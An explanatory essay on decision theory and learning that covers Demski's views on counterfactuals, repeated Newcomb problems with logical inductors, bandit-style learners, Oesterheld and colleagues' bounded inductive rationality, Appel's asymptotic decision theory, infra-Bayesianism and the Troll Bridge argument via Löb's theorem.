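An agent that plays Newcomb's problem every day builds up a record in which taking one box has paid well and taking both has paid badly. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski describes how such an agent could still fail to learn to one-box. His agent takes its expectations from a logical inductor, a market of beliefs that no efficient trader can exploit without limit.

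The small box holds $1. The big box holds $10 if a perfect predictor expects the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The market's probability that the agent will one-box today is p. Some traders accept what Demski calls the physical causality hypothesis, under which the contents of the big box stay the same whatever the agent does. They value one-boxing at $10p and two-boxing at $(1 + 10p). Others accept the logical causality hypothesis, under which the prediction varies with the act. They value one-boxing at $10 and two-boxing at $1.

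| p | One box, physical | Both boxes, physical | One box, logical | Both boxes, logical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $1 | $10 | $1 |
| 1/2 | $5 | $6 | $10 | $1 |
| 1 | $10 | $11 | $10 | $1 |

The logical hypothesis is always right about the act the agent takes. But if the agent is certain of its act, the physical hypothesis is right about that act too, and they differ only about the act the agent won't take. An agent that mostly believes the physical hypothesis and is sure it will two-box gets the $1 it expected, so it learns nothing. Demski doesn't object to that case.

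In the interesting rounds, the agent doesn't know what it will do, because the two acts look about equally good once it counts the value of what it might learn from them. At p = 1/2, the physical values are wrong by $5 whichever act the agent takes, so traders who rely on them seem certain to lose their money.

### One round at even odds

A contract on an act is worth whatever the agent would get from that act today. Suppose the physical traders hold most of the money, so the one-boxing contract costs $5 and the two-boxing contract costs $6. A logical trader buys the one-boxing contract, which it values at $10, and sells the two-boxing contract, which it values at $1.

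The agent takes one box and gets $10. The price of the one-boxing contract must move to $10, because a counterfactual about the act the agent took must match what happened. This rule doesn't apply to the two-boxing contract. The physical traders now know that the big box was full, so they conclude that taking both boxes would have paid $11, and the contract's price rises from $6 to $11. The logical trader has gained $5 on one contract and lost $5 on the other. Nobody will observe what two-boxing would have paid that day, so its price can stay at $11 permanently.

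If the agent had taken both boxes, the prices would have fallen to $0 and $1, and the logical trader would again have broken even. If p is accurate, betting only on one-boxing gives the logical trader no expected profit, because the contract costs 10p dollars and ends up worth $10 with probability p and nothing otherwise. The physical traders mispredict the agent's act, but on average they correctly predict where their own later trades will push the prices.

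A causal decision theorist will see nothing wrong with this. The big box held $10 and the small one $1, so taking both would have brought $11. Demski replies that it is irrational to keep expecting less from one-boxing when it has earned more on average. This disagreement is the old dispute about biased samples. A separate worry is that the market would protect the physical hypothesis just as well if it were false, because the hypothesis's supporters set the only price that could count against it.

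### Could the physical traders lose after all?

Demski hadn't proved that the physical hypothesis survives. He had tried to show that it would lose money, and failed.

A reader argued in the comments that it might lose. The physical traders hold contracts on acts that never happened, and these are worth only what someone else will pay. The logical traders would offer about $1 for the two-boxing contract, not $11. Any price between those valuations might count as the market price. If the price stayed at $6, the logical trader in the example would keep its $5 profit on one-boxing and lose nothing on two-boxing.

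Demski answered that a logical inductor sets each price where purchases and sales balance. Traders with more money have more influence on that price, and the physical traders change their valuation as soon as they see what the agent did. The reader then imagined traders who buy or sell a fixed amount until the price is very close to their own valuation. A market of such traders could leave the price unchanged, but the reader admitted that adding other kinds of traders would prevent this. The discussion ended without a proof either way.

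### Refunding the bets

The logical trader does much better if the market refunds every bet on an act the agent doesn't take. These are the profits at p = 1/2:

| | Agent takes one box | Agent takes both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Standing bets: buy one-boxing at $5 | +$5 | −$5 |
| Standing bets: sell two-boxing at $6 | −$5 | +$5 |
| **Total with standing bets** | $0 | $0 |
| Refunded bets: buy one-boxing at $5 | +$5 | refund |
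| Refunded bets: sell two-boxing at $6 | refund | +$5 |
| **Total with refunded bets** | +$5 | +$5 |

For other values of p, the logical trader gains 10(1 − p) when the agent one-boxes and 10p when it two-boxes. Its average profit with refunded bets is therefore:

p × 10(1 − p) + (1 − p) × 10p = 20p(1 − p)

As the logical traders grow richer at the physical traders' expense, the prices should approach $10 and $1, and the agent should start to one-box. But the logical traders' profit depends on the agent remaining unsure whether it will two-box. The profit is about 20 cents a round at p = 0.01, and zero if the agent is certain to two-box.

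Benson-Tilsen's scheme, which judges traders only by the act the agent took, works on the same principle. In a logical inductor, the price of an ordinary conditional bet responds to any proof that an act leads to a bad result, and this causes the trouble in Troll Bridge. Demski wanted a slightly different refunded bet, one whose price depends on what happens when the agent actually takes the act. In the comments he proposed binding the two halves of a conditional bet into one contract that traders can't split, but he conceded that it sounded like "a huge hack". It would also mean giving up the standard formula P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B), even when P(B) is above zero.

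### Permissive and restrictive theories

Standing bets belong to what Demski calls the permissive theory of counterfactuals, which Eisenstat used to favour. It constrains counterfactuals the way probability theory constrains beliefs. The laws of probability require the probabilities of rain and no rain to add up to one, but they don't determine how likely rain is. Similarly, the permissive theory has one firm rule, that counterfactuals must be right about the act the agent takes. Any further rules must be weak enough to allow two-boxing. An agent can start with either the physical or the logical hypothesis, and it always takes the act with the highest counterfactual expectation.

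Demski's alternative, the restrictive theory, adds enough rules that an agent's counterfactual expectations approach its conditional expectations as it learns. The rules mustn't force the two to be equal at every moment, or the agent would run into Troll Bridge again. Demski had not found such rules, but he thought they might be extra axioms for standing bets or something closer to refunded bets.

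Eisenstat at one point defended an agent that never abandons the physical hypothesis. Such an agent always expects an extra dollar from taking both boxes, so it one-boxes only as an experiment. It can therefore believe, consistently with every $10 it has won, that the predictor fills the big box for experimenters but would leave it empty for anyone who one-boxed for the money.

Demski agrees that an agent in that situation can't learn whether the belief is true, but he doesn't think this justifies a learning rule that protects the physical hypothesis everywhere. He thinks an agent choosing between $5 and $10 should be able to learn which option pays more by trying them, and that the permissive theory gets in the way of such simple lessons. He concedes that the restrictive theory might prevent an agent from taking Eisenstat's predictor seriously. In that case, a permissive agent that happened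 to start with the right belief would do better against that predictor.

### Experiments worth their cost

Both theories need the agent to try acts that don't look best. Forced exploration would achieve this, but it would also make the agent try disastrous acts. Demski instead relies on value-of-information exploration, in which the agent tries an act because what it may learn is worth more than the immediate loss.

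For example, a familiar lever pays $1 every round. An unfamiliar lever has a 1% chance of always paying $10, and otherwise always pays nothing. It pays 10 cents on average, so trying it once costs an expected 90 cents. If it does pay $10, the agent gains $9 in every later round. An agent that values each round at 99% of the one before expects a later gain of 0.01 × $9 × 99 = $8.91, so it tries the lever. If it values each round at 90% of the one before, the expected gain is 0.01 × $9 × 9 = $0.81, which is less than 90 cents, so it never tries the lever or learns whether it pays $10.

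Newcomb's problem complicates this kind of experiment because the result depends on how likely the agent was to perform it. If the agent is certain to one-box as a test, both hypotheses predict $10 and the agent learns nothing. One-boxing would be most informative if the agent were certain not to do it, since the physical hypothesis then predicts $0 and the logical one $10. An agent that values the information enough can't settle on either act, because deciding to experiment makes the experiment pointless and deciding not to makes it attractive again. This is one way the agent can end up at the intermediate values of p where the two hypotheses disagree.

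Demski claims that if an agent's counterfactual and conditional expectations keep disagreeing, it will go on testing the disagreement and the two will converge. He gives several conditions:

- The agent doesn't fear traps, which are acts whose damage it could never undo. A simple version of the result would assume that the agent is nearly certain there are none and is right about this. Demski hoped for a stronger version, in which fear of traps is the only thing that stops an agent from exploring enough.
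- The agent gets good feedback about how much utility its acts produce, for instance a reward after every round.
- The agent is patient, so that later rounds count for almost as much as the present one.

For the permissive theory, Demski expects to need the further assumption that the agent doesn't face Newcomb-like problems, or is at least confident that it doesn't. Experiments alone can't separate the physical hypothesis from the logical one if bets on untaken acts remain in force. These are all conjectures that Demski hoped somebody would prove.

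The condition about traps is demanding, because an agent can't safely check it. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) measured the benefits and drawbacks of caution about traps. They built an agent on Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism, which allows uncertainty without probabilities and favours the option with the best worst-case expected value. The agent chose repeatedly between two levers, one of which gave 1 point with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In "risky" worlds, the better lever also had a small chance of losing the agent 1,000 points.

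When 99% of worlds were risky, a conventional Bayesian agent that thought only 1% were risky suffered a catastrophe in 65% of runs. The infra-Bayesian agent did so in 4%, the same as a Bayesian agent that knew the true odds. When only 1% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent stayed on the worse lever to avoid traps and typically ended up 39.6 points behind the best possible policy, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent that knew the odds.

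Demski suggests that a human supervisor could warn an agent about traps and correct counterfactual expectations that look badly wrong. This might make more learning safe, but it wouldn't settle Newcomb's problem. If the agent takes only the big box and the supervisor then opens both, the supervisor finds $11 in total but still has to decide whether the agent could have got all $11.

### Earlier agents that explored at random

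Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had already built versions of both decision theories from logical inductors. In both, the agent explores on a small share of rounds that no efficient predictor can pick out in advance, so it keeps trying every act. On the other rounds, the evidential version ranks acts by its expectations conditional on each act. The causal version ranks them by its expectations conditional on taking each act while exploring, much as a medical researcher relies on randomized trials.

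Demski tested the evidential version on a Newcomb problem in which the predictor uses the same logical inductor as the agent and fills the big box with probability p. He proved that the agent learns to take both boxes whenever it isn't exploring. The agent knows p as well as the predictor does, so its choice to one-box gives it no further evidence about the box. With the same $1 and $10, its conditional expectations approach 10p for one-boxing and 1 + 10p for two-boxing, which are the physical values. As it learns to two-box, p falls until only exploration keeps it above zero, and the agent earns little more than $1 a round, while a program that reliably one-boxed would earn nearly $10.

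So conditional expectations don't guarantee one-boxing. The result is a version of the tickle defence. Refunded bets wouldn't help the logical traders here either, since the physical values are accurate for both acts. Such bets do help in Demski's 2021 example, because the predictor there knows what the agent will do even when the agent doesn't. The earlier evidential and causal agents also one-box against such a predictor. The causal agent does so because it wins $10 whenever it explores by taking one box and only $1 when it explores by taking both.

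Random exploration also causes a more general problem. Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, points out that an agent may take an act because it looks best or because the exploration rule selected it, and other agents may be able to predict only the first kind of act. He describes an evidential agent in a prisoner's dilemma with an opponent of similar power that tries to imitate it. Suppose both start by cooperating. When the agent defects at random, the opponent doesn't predict this and still cooperates, so the agent does better than it would have by cooperating. The agent learns to defect, and the opponent comes to expect this.

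An agent that explores for the value of information chooses its experiments, so a perfect predictor foresees them like any other choice. The agent's evidence about one-boxing then comes from deliberately one-boxing, although Eisenstat's agent could still insist that one-boxing for a different purpose would have a different result.

### The unfinished mathematics

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2021) announced Demski's post in its newsletter and included his assessment that the problem of counterfactuals was "mostly settled", apart from some mathematics. He wrote in the comments afterwards that he should have put this more modestly. Later readers asked whether anyone had seriously attempted the mathematics, and no answer appears in the discussion. One of them offered a theory of logical counterfactuals that would avoid Demski's Dutch book, but said it had no account of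 learning.

Demski sketched one small piece of a learning theory. Suppose an agent plays rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who can predict its decisions but not the outcome of a random device. The agent can choose a particular move or let the device pick each move with probability one third. A trader predicts that no option does better in the long run than this equal mixture. If the trader keeps losing money, the opponent must be playing badly and the agent is doing better than the mixture would. If the trader makes money, the agent learns to use the mixture. Either way, the agent should eventually do at least as well as the mixture, even if the opponent plays badly for a while to mislead it.

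Aryal and colleagues also ran their agent on Newcomb's problem, with the same $1 and $10. It one-boxed when the predictor's accuracy, p, was above 55%, which is when 10p exceeds 1 + 10(1 − p). But they gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn.

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) prove in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* that experience can teach one-boxing. They leave the rewards of untaken acts undefined, so two-boxing has no price that could stay at $11 after the agent takes one box. A hypothesis in their theory recommends an act and promises a reward. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent expects to get, the agent has to keep testing it, and may go on rejecting it only if the rewards in those tests fall further and further short of what it promised.

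In Demski's example, the agent gets $10 every time it tests the hypothesis "take one box and get $10", but only $1 every time it tests "take both boxes and get $11". The agent can't keep rejecting the first hypothesis, so it must come to expect at least $10 a round. It also must not overestimate its rewards on average in the long run. It can meet both requirements only by one-boxing in almost every round.

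Oesterheld and colleagues thus proved the result Demski wanted for repeated Newcomb problems, but without the counterfactual expectations that his restrictive theory was supposed to provide. They conjecture that one could build such agents by combining logical inductors with randomization. The agents have to test hypotheses that predict large rewards, however dangerous the recommended act might be, so the theory doesn't protect them from traps.

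## Agents that learn from the rewards of their own actions

Many learning programs keep a running estimate of the reward from each act, update it only when they take that act, and usually choose the act with the highest estimate. In Newcomb's problem, such an agent may learn to take one box or both, depending on whether the predictor responds to the agent's act or to its policy. It therefore doesn't always side with evidential decision theory, even though it learns only from the acts it takes.

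*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies problems where the reward depends on both the act and the agent's policy, which is the set of probabilities with which it chooses its acts. In one example, a self-driving car chooses at random each day whether to drive cautiously or aggressively. Other drivers can't tell which style the car has chosen, so this experiment may show that caution prevents accidents and adds little travel time. But if such cars always drive cautiously and people know it, other drivers cut in front of them and their journeys take much longer. The experiment misses this delay because it measures the effect of driving cautiously on a given day while the car's policy is still random.

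In their version of Newcomb's problem, the small box holds 5 and the big box holds 10 or nothing. The agent one-boxes with probability p. The predictor knows p but not which act the agent will pick, and fills the big box with probability p. The average rewards are:

One-boxing: 10p

Two-boxing: 5 + 10p

The policy as a whole: p × 10p + (1 − p) × (5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p

Under any given policy, two-boxing earns 5 more than one-boxing. But the best policy is to one-box every time, which earns 10 a round. A learner that keeps trying both acts compares what each earns under its current policy, so it drifts towards two-boxing and ends up earning 5 a round.

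The same learner one-boxes if the predictor foresees the act. With 95% accuracy, one-boxing earns 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 on average and two-boxing earns 0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × 15 = 5.5, whatever the agent's policy. Bell and colleagues point out that this is an ordinary learning problem, because the reward depends only on the act. Kosoy has observed that almost any reasonable learning algorithm learns to one-box when this version is repeated. Bell and colleagues consider the version in which the predictor foresees the policy more realistic for AI systems, since a program can choose pseudo-randomly while its source code reveals the probabilities.

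So the learner makes the causal choice against a predictor of policies and the evidential choice against a predictor of acts. In both cases, its estimates approach the expected reward given the act and its current policy. An evidential decision theorist who knew p and treated it as settled would also two-box against a predictor of policies, as in the tickle defence.

### Ratifiable policies

Bell and colleagues prove that learners of this kind can settle only on ratifiable policies. A policy is strongly ratifiable if every act it sometimes takes has the highest expected reward, given that the agent follows that policy. In their Newcomb problem, the only strongly ratifiable policy is to always two-box.

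To see why, suppose a learner settled on one-boxing 90% of the time. Its estimates would approach 9 for one-boxing and 14 for two-boxing. It would then two-box more often, which contradicts the supposition that it had settled. The proof assumes (1) that the probability of the learner taking an act with the highest estimate, or very nearly the highest, approaches one, and (2) that if the policy settles, the estimates approach the true average rewards under that policy. Standard algorithms such as Q-learning meet the second assumption if they keep trying every act, use suitable learning rates, and face rewards that vary continuously with the policy.

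An agent that stops exploring has to meet only the weaker condition that all the acts it still takes earn the same. Any policy of always taking the same act meets this condition. A learner that stopped two-boxing early enough could therefore keep one-boxing and earn 10 a round, without discovering that two-boxing would look better.

A ratifiable policy can also be worse than another ratifiable policy. Suppose the agent plays a coordination game against an opponent who follows the same policy. Each gets 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and nothing if they choose differently. An agent that almost always chooses B earns about 1 a round, and its occasional experiments with A earn almost nothing because the opponent is usually still choosing B. The agent can therefore keep choosing B permanently, although always choosing A would earn 2 a round.

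### Policies that never settle

Some learners can't reach a ratifiable policy. In a repeated version of Death in Damascus, surviving is worth 10 and Death picks each city with the same probability as the man does. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time, which earns an average of 5 a round and is also the best policy.

Suppose the man goes to the city with the higher estimate 90% of the time and to the other city 10% of the time. While Damascus has the higher estimate, going there earns 10 × 0.1 = 1 on average, and going to Aleppo earns 10 × 0.9 = 9. Eventually Aleppo's estimate overtakes Damascus's, and the two average rewards swap. The man's policy keeps jumping between going to Damascus 90% of the time and going to Aleppo 90% of the time.

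In the long run he spends about half his time in each city. Death knows which city he currently favours, so the agent earns 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.8 a round rather than 5. If he explores less, he earns even less.

His estimates are nevertheless accurate. If each estimate averages the rewards from all his past visits to that city, both approach 1.8. He therefore avoids the causal decision theorist's mistake of expecting 5 from each city, but he still misses the better policy because he compares acts, not policies.

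A learner can mix more evenly between actions if its probability of choosing each one rises smoothly with that action's estimated value, as in the softmax method. Bell and colleagues tested this on a variant where meeting Death in Aleppo is worth 5 instead of 0. The best policy, which is also the only ratifiable one, is to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time, for an average of about 6.67 per round. They ran at least 20,000 simulations of 5,000 rounds each for every rate at which the learner reduced its randomness. The learner reliably found the mixed policy if it reduced its randomness slowly enough.

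Slow reduction doesn't always work. Bell and colleagues constructed a three-act problem where the only ratifiable policy gives each act equal probability. Near that policy, an act earns more when the agent's policy picks it more often, so any small imbalance grows. They proved that a softmax learner that keeps exploring will almost surely never settle on a policy.

Bell and colleagues suspect the same thing happens in a version of rock-paper-scissors where a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10, and the opponent copies the agent's probabilities. Always playing rock would earn 0 a round, but it isn't ratifiable because paper would then earn 1. The only ratifiable policy mixes the three moves equally and averages −3 a round. In five simulated runs, agents that took the best-looking move 99% of the time kept switching between moves, staying with each one for longer and longer. Five runs of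 a softmax learner suggested that it doesn't settle either, but the researchers couldn't prove this.

One remedy is to assign values to policies instead of acts. Bell and colleagues cite Albert and Heiner (2001) and Oesterheld (2018), in which agents do this and learn the policy with the highest evidential expected utility. In the Newcomb problem above, such an agent would compare 5 + 5p for different values of p and learn to one-box. Learning leads to the best result when the agent assigns values to whatever the predictor responds to.

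### Hypotheses that make promises

Oesterheld and colleagues proved that their agents learn to one-box, but under their definitions this result also depends on the type of predictor. As described earlier, the agents must not overestimate their rewards on average in the long run, and they may keep rejecting a hypothesis only if the rewards in its tests fall further and further short of what it promised. All rewards lie between 0 and 1.

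Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent by holding an auction in each round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or its whole budget if that is lower. The highest bidder chooses the act, pays its bid and receives the reward. Every hypothesis also gets an allowance, which becomes negligible per round but adds up without limit over time.

In a simplified version of the box offer, a safe act pays 0.5. A risky act pays 1 if the agent's program picks the safe act and 0 if it picks the risky one, so an agent that takes the risky act always gets 0. There are only two hypotheses. The cautious one recommends the safe act and promises 0.5, and the bold one recommends the risky act and promises 1. Each gets an allowance of 1/n before bidding in round n, and the cautious one wins ties.

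| Round | Bold budget and bid | Cautious bid | Act | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | risky | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | safe | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.50 | risky | 0 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.50 | safe | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.50 | safe | 0.5 |
| 6 | 0.62 | 0.50 | risky | 0 |

The bold hypothesis loses its whole budget whenever it wins, and takes longer each time to rebuild enough for another test. It wins 8 of the first 100 rounds and 12 of the first 1,000. The agent therefore earns 494 in 1,000 rounds, close to the 500 it would get by always choosing the safe act. A causal agent whose probability of taking the risky act stays near one half would earn about 250.

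Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if such an agent can efficiently identify an option that always pays at least a certain amount when taken, it earns at least that amount on average in the long run. They describe this as protection against schemes for extracting money. A bookie may win some early rounds, but can't keep profiting from an agent that could have refused for free. The agent doesn't need coherent prices for this, because it learns from its losses.

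A similar result covers rewards that the agent can't predict. Suppose one option pays a remote binary digit of π and another pays a known amount. If the agent can't predict the digits better than chance, it learns to choose the digit only when the known amount is below 0.5. Another version covers truly random rewards, which extends the result about one-boxing to predictors that make random errors.

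The agent always needs slightly more computing time than its hypotheses. Otherwise, a hypothesis could compute the agent's next act, recommend a different one and predict the maximum reward for it. The agent would keep rejecting this hypothesis without ever testing it.

In simple problems where the environment predicts the agent, Oesterheld and colleagues say that their agents generally side with evidential decision theory. For them to one-box, taking one box must actually bring the large reward. This holds for a deterministic agent even if the predictor sees only the agent's probabilities, because the agent gives all the probability to one act in each round. It may fail for an agent that tests hypotheses at random. If such an agent usually two-boxes and only rarely tests one-boxing, the predictor will leave the big box empty in almost all the tests. The agent can then reject the hypothesis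 "take one box and get the large reward" and settle on two-boxing without violating either condition.

The result is even less definite when two of these agents play each other. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the agents can learn any pattern of play that gives each player more than it could guarantee alone, or a pattern arbitrarily close to it. In a prisoner's dilemma, suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 0.6, mutual defection gives each 0.2, and a lone defector gets 1 while the other player gets nothing. The players can cooperate in nearly every round if each tests defection only when the other is also defecting. Defection then earns 0.2 in every test, so both players reject the claim that it earns 1. But the players can also learn to defect almost all the time. The result therefore supports neither decision theory here, and the outcome depends on when the agents run their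 tests.

### What regret measures

Researchers often judge learning algorithms by their regret, which is how much more some benchmark would have earned than the agent did. A typical guarantee is that the average regret per round approaches zero. In Newcomb-like problems, whether such a guarantee supports causal or evidential decision theory can depend on the benchmark.

Oesterheld and colleagues give an example where one-boxing is worth 1/4 + p/2 and two-boxing is worth p/4 more, where p is again the probability of one-boxing.

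| | Always two-box (p = 0) | Always one-box (p = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Value of the best act, with p held fixed | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Regret compared with the best act | 0 | 0.25 |
| Regret compared with the best policy | 0.50 | 0 |

An agent that minimizes regret compared with the best act always two-boxes and gets the lowest possible reward. Regret for one-boxing is measured against a two-boxing payoff that depends on the agent being a one-boxer, which is how causal decision theory compares the two acts. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore don't require their agents to have low regret.

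### Appel's regret bound

Appel proved a regret bound for another kind of learner, which follows asymptotic decision theory. As *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* explains, this agent uses a logical inductor and a finite list of "embedders". An embedder is a model of the decision problem with a gap where the agent goes, so one can insert any strategy and see what it would earn. The agent repeats three steps:

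1. It inserts itself into each embedder and discards those that don't reproduce the rewards it actually gets. Appel calls this the reality filter.
2. For each remaining embedder, it finds the strategy that does best there.
3. It picks the embedder that offers the highest reward and follows the best strategy for it.

This agent can one-box even when the predictor is too weak to foresee rare experiments, a case in which the earlier logical-inductor agents learn to two-box. It can do so because it considers what would happen if its whole strategy were "always take one box", which the predictor can easily foresee.

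But several embedders can pass the reality filter while disagreeing about what other strategies would earn. Suppose a demon predicts which of two boxes the agent will take and puts $1,000 in the other one. One box is shiny, and the agent values it at $10 even when it is empty. Embedder A inserts an act only where the agent chooses, and leaves the demon predicting the original agent. Embedder B inserts the act into the demon's prediction too. If the agent takes the shiny box 50.5% of the time, the expected payoffs are:

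| What goes into the gap | Embedder A | Embedder B |
|---|---|---|
| "Take the shiny box" | $505 | $10 |
| "Take the plain box" | $505 | $0 |
| The agent itself | $5.05 | $5.05 |

Both embedders correctly give $5.05 for the agent itself, so both pass the reality filter. The agent then prefers embedder A because it seems to offer $505.

In *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* (2018), Appel added a second filter. It was a response to a similar failure in which the agent crashed into a copy of itself in a game of chicken. For each act a, the following quantity must approach zero:

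P(a) × |payoff from inserting a − payoff from inserting the agent, given that it does a|

This is Demski's requirement that the counterfactual and conditional expectations agree. Multiplying by P(a) exempts acts the agent almost never takes, because its conditional expectations for those acts may be unreliable. Embedder A fails the test, since 0.505 × ($505 − $10) is about $250. Embedder B passes, and an agent that uses it takes the shiny box every time for $10.

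With both filters in place, the agent's average regret approaches zero compared with an agent that knows the true embedder and always picks the act that looks best in it. Appel's proof assumes four things:

- The agent's expectations of its rewards become accurate on average.
- Its expectations of what the benchmark agent would earn also become accurate on average.
- The true embedder is on the list and passes the reality filter.
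- The true embedder also passes the second filter, so the two expectations agree in it.

Because of the last assumption, the theorem can't support causal or evidential choices where the two expectations differ. If embedder A is the true description of the demon's game, the theorem doesn't apply. Appel replies that in the known simple examples of this kind, there is an equally accurate embedder in which the act also influences the opponent. Choosing that embedder amounts to adopting the evidential valuation.

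A commenter, apparently Demski, also questioned the benchmark. If the predictor can't foresee the agent's exploration, the benchmark agent takes both boxes, so low regret compared with it is no great achievement. The commenter also knew of no case where Appel's agent does better than an ordinary logical-inductor agent. Appel had hoped to let the list of embedders grow over time, but couldn't show that the true embedder would still pass the reality filter.

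### Preparing for the worst prediction

Kosoy and Appel developed infra-Bayesianism. *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped* (adamShimi, 2021) describes it as groundwork for a theory of learning when the truth isn't among the agent's hypotheses. An agent can't hold a complete model of a predictor more complex than itself, so each of its hypotheses describes some property of the environment and allows every probability distribution with that property. The agent plans for the worst of these distributions. If the agent is patient and can learn which properties hold, it should eventually earn at least as much as it could have guaranteed if it had known them from the start.

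A device called the "Nirvana trick" extends this to predictors. The agent considers one environment for each possible prediction. If its behaviour contradicts the prediction in some environment, it counts that as an infinite reward. For a perfect predictor, with $1 in the small box and $10 or nothing in the big one, the values are:

| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both boxes | Worst case |
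|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $10 | infinite | $10 |
| Take both boxes | infinite | $1 | $1 |

The infinite rewards ensure that an environment with a wrong prediction is never the worst case, so the agent can ignore it without being optimistic. The agent then compares $10 with $1 and takes one box.

Kosoy claims that in repeated predictor problems, an infra-Bayesian agent learns to get as much reward as the best policy chosen in advance. The problem must be learnable, which rules out traps, and it must be "pseudocausal", meaning roughly that the predictor may respond to what the agent would do in some situation only if that situation has a chance of arising.

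The transparent version of Newcomb's problem shows why this condition matters. Suppose the predictor fills the big box only if it predicts that the agent would take that box alone on seeing it full, and suppose the agent's policy is to take it alone. In one of the agent's environments, the predictor wrongly expects the agent to take both boxes and leaves the big box empty. The agent then never sees the big box full, so it never gets the chance to contradict the prediction. The infinite reward therefore doesn't apply, and the agent's worst case is the $1 in the small box. If the predictor occasionally fills the big box by mistake, the agent can contradict the prediction, so the infinite reward applies and $1 is no longer the worst case.

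Infra-Bayesian agents agree with evidential decision theorists in the original Newcomb's problem, but not in general. For example, they pay the $10 in repeated counterfactual mugging, while followers of causal or evidential decision theory do not. Their learning guarantee favours the policy that would have been best to adopt beforehand.

Aryal and colleagues built an agent that one-boxes against an accurate predictor that reads its policy. The agent also finds the best policy in the coordination game and in both versions of Death in Damascus, where it has to randomize. It avoids the failures that Bell and colleagues found, but it does so by planning over policies rather than learning, since it knows the rules of these problems from the start.

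Their regret bounds are also linear, so the average shortfall per round need not disappear. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) comes closer to a learning guarantee, giving upper and lower bounds on regret for agents that repeatedly choose between options under imprecise hypotheses.

Planning for the worst case can also stop an agent from learning from its rewards. In another experiment, Aryal and colleagues gave their agent two levers. The first paid 1 point with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown process could change both probabilities every round. The agent always pulled the second lever, which guaranteed an average of at least 0.4 points. It would keep doing so even if the first lever had paid more for a long time, because the process might be an opponent that lowers the first lever's payoff once the agent switches.

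## Troll Bridge and blackmail: predictions about actions never taken

An agent that always pulls the same lever never finds out what the other lever would have paid. This limits both the Dutch book argument and the learning argument against causal decision theory. A bookie can profit from an agent's mistaken expectation about an act only if the agent might perform it, and a record of results covers only the acts the agent took. Demski called this "a major caveat" to his argument from learning. A causal agent and an evidential agent could each predict the results of its own acts perfectly and still settle on different acts, because each has an untested belief about the act it doesn't take.

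### A troll that punishes bad reasoning

In Troll Bridge, an agent wants to cross a bridge that a troll will blow up if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", such as a fault in its logic. *Troll Bridge* presents the main results, which Eisenstat proved. In the simplest version, the agent reasons in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. It looks for proofs of statements like "if I cross, my utility is 10" and takes the act with the highest provable utility. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, meaning its axioms imply a contradiction.

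| | Arithmetic is consistent | Arithmetic is inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| Cross | +10 | −10 |
| Stay | 0 | 0 |

Almost all mathematicians believe that Peano arithmetic is consistent, so the bridge is almost certainly safe, but the agent proves that crossing would blow it up.

The proof uses a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It says that if one can prove in arithmetic that "if S is provable, then S is true", for some statement S, then one can also prove S. For example, let S be "0 = 1". A proof in arithmetic that arithmetic is consistent would show that "0 = 1" isn't provable. This would also prove "if '0 = 1' is provable, then 0 = 1", because an if-then statement is true whenever its "if" part is false. By Löb's theorem, one could then prove that 0 = 1. So one can't prove in arithmetic that arithmetic is consistent unless arithmetic is inconsistent, which is Gödel's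 second incompleteness theorem.

Now let S be the statement "if the agent crosses, its utility is −10". The agent can reason as follows:

1. Suppose that the agent crosses and that S is provable.
2. The agent crosses only if it has found a proof that crossing gives 10 or 0.
3. Arithmetic therefore proves that crossing gives −10 and also that it gives something else. Since the agent does cross, arithmetic is inconsistent.
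4. The troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
5. So if S is provable, S is true.
6. By Löb's theorem, S is provable.

The agent can also prove that staying gives 0, so it stays.

One reader objected that the first step supposes something that can't happen if arithmetic is consistent. Demski replied that a proof may start from any supposition, because logic only determines what would follow from it. Another reader thought the agent's reasoning was quite sane, because an agent that crosses must have proved that crossing is a good idea. It would then have proved its own logic consistent, which is possible only if that logic is inconsistent. A commenter on *Pitfalls with Proofs*, which retells the story, also connects the agent's refusal to cross to Gödel's theorem.

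An agent that acts only on proofs has some reason not to cross, since it can't prove the bridge is safe. But it is odd for the agent to be certain that the bridge would blow up, as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent. Demski compares this to chess, where a player should work out where a move leads without assuming that only a mad player would make it. Otherwise the player might reject a good move because it looks mad, when it looks mad only because the player rejects it.

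### Refusing at any odds

An agent that weighs probabilities makes a clearer mistake. Suppose the agent normally takes the act with the higher conditional expectation and stays if there is a tie. Under the "chicken rule", it also immediately takes any act to which it gives probability zero. This means that if its logic is sound, it never gives an act probability zero, so its conditional expectations are always defined. The troll now blows up the bridge if the chicken rule makes the agent cross, which can happen only if the agent's logic is unsound.

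If S were provable, the agent's conditional expectation for crossing would be −10, less than the 0 for staying. The agent could then cross only because of the chicken rule, and the troll would blow up the bridge. So if S is provable, S is true. By Löb's theorem, S is therefore provable, and the agent stays.

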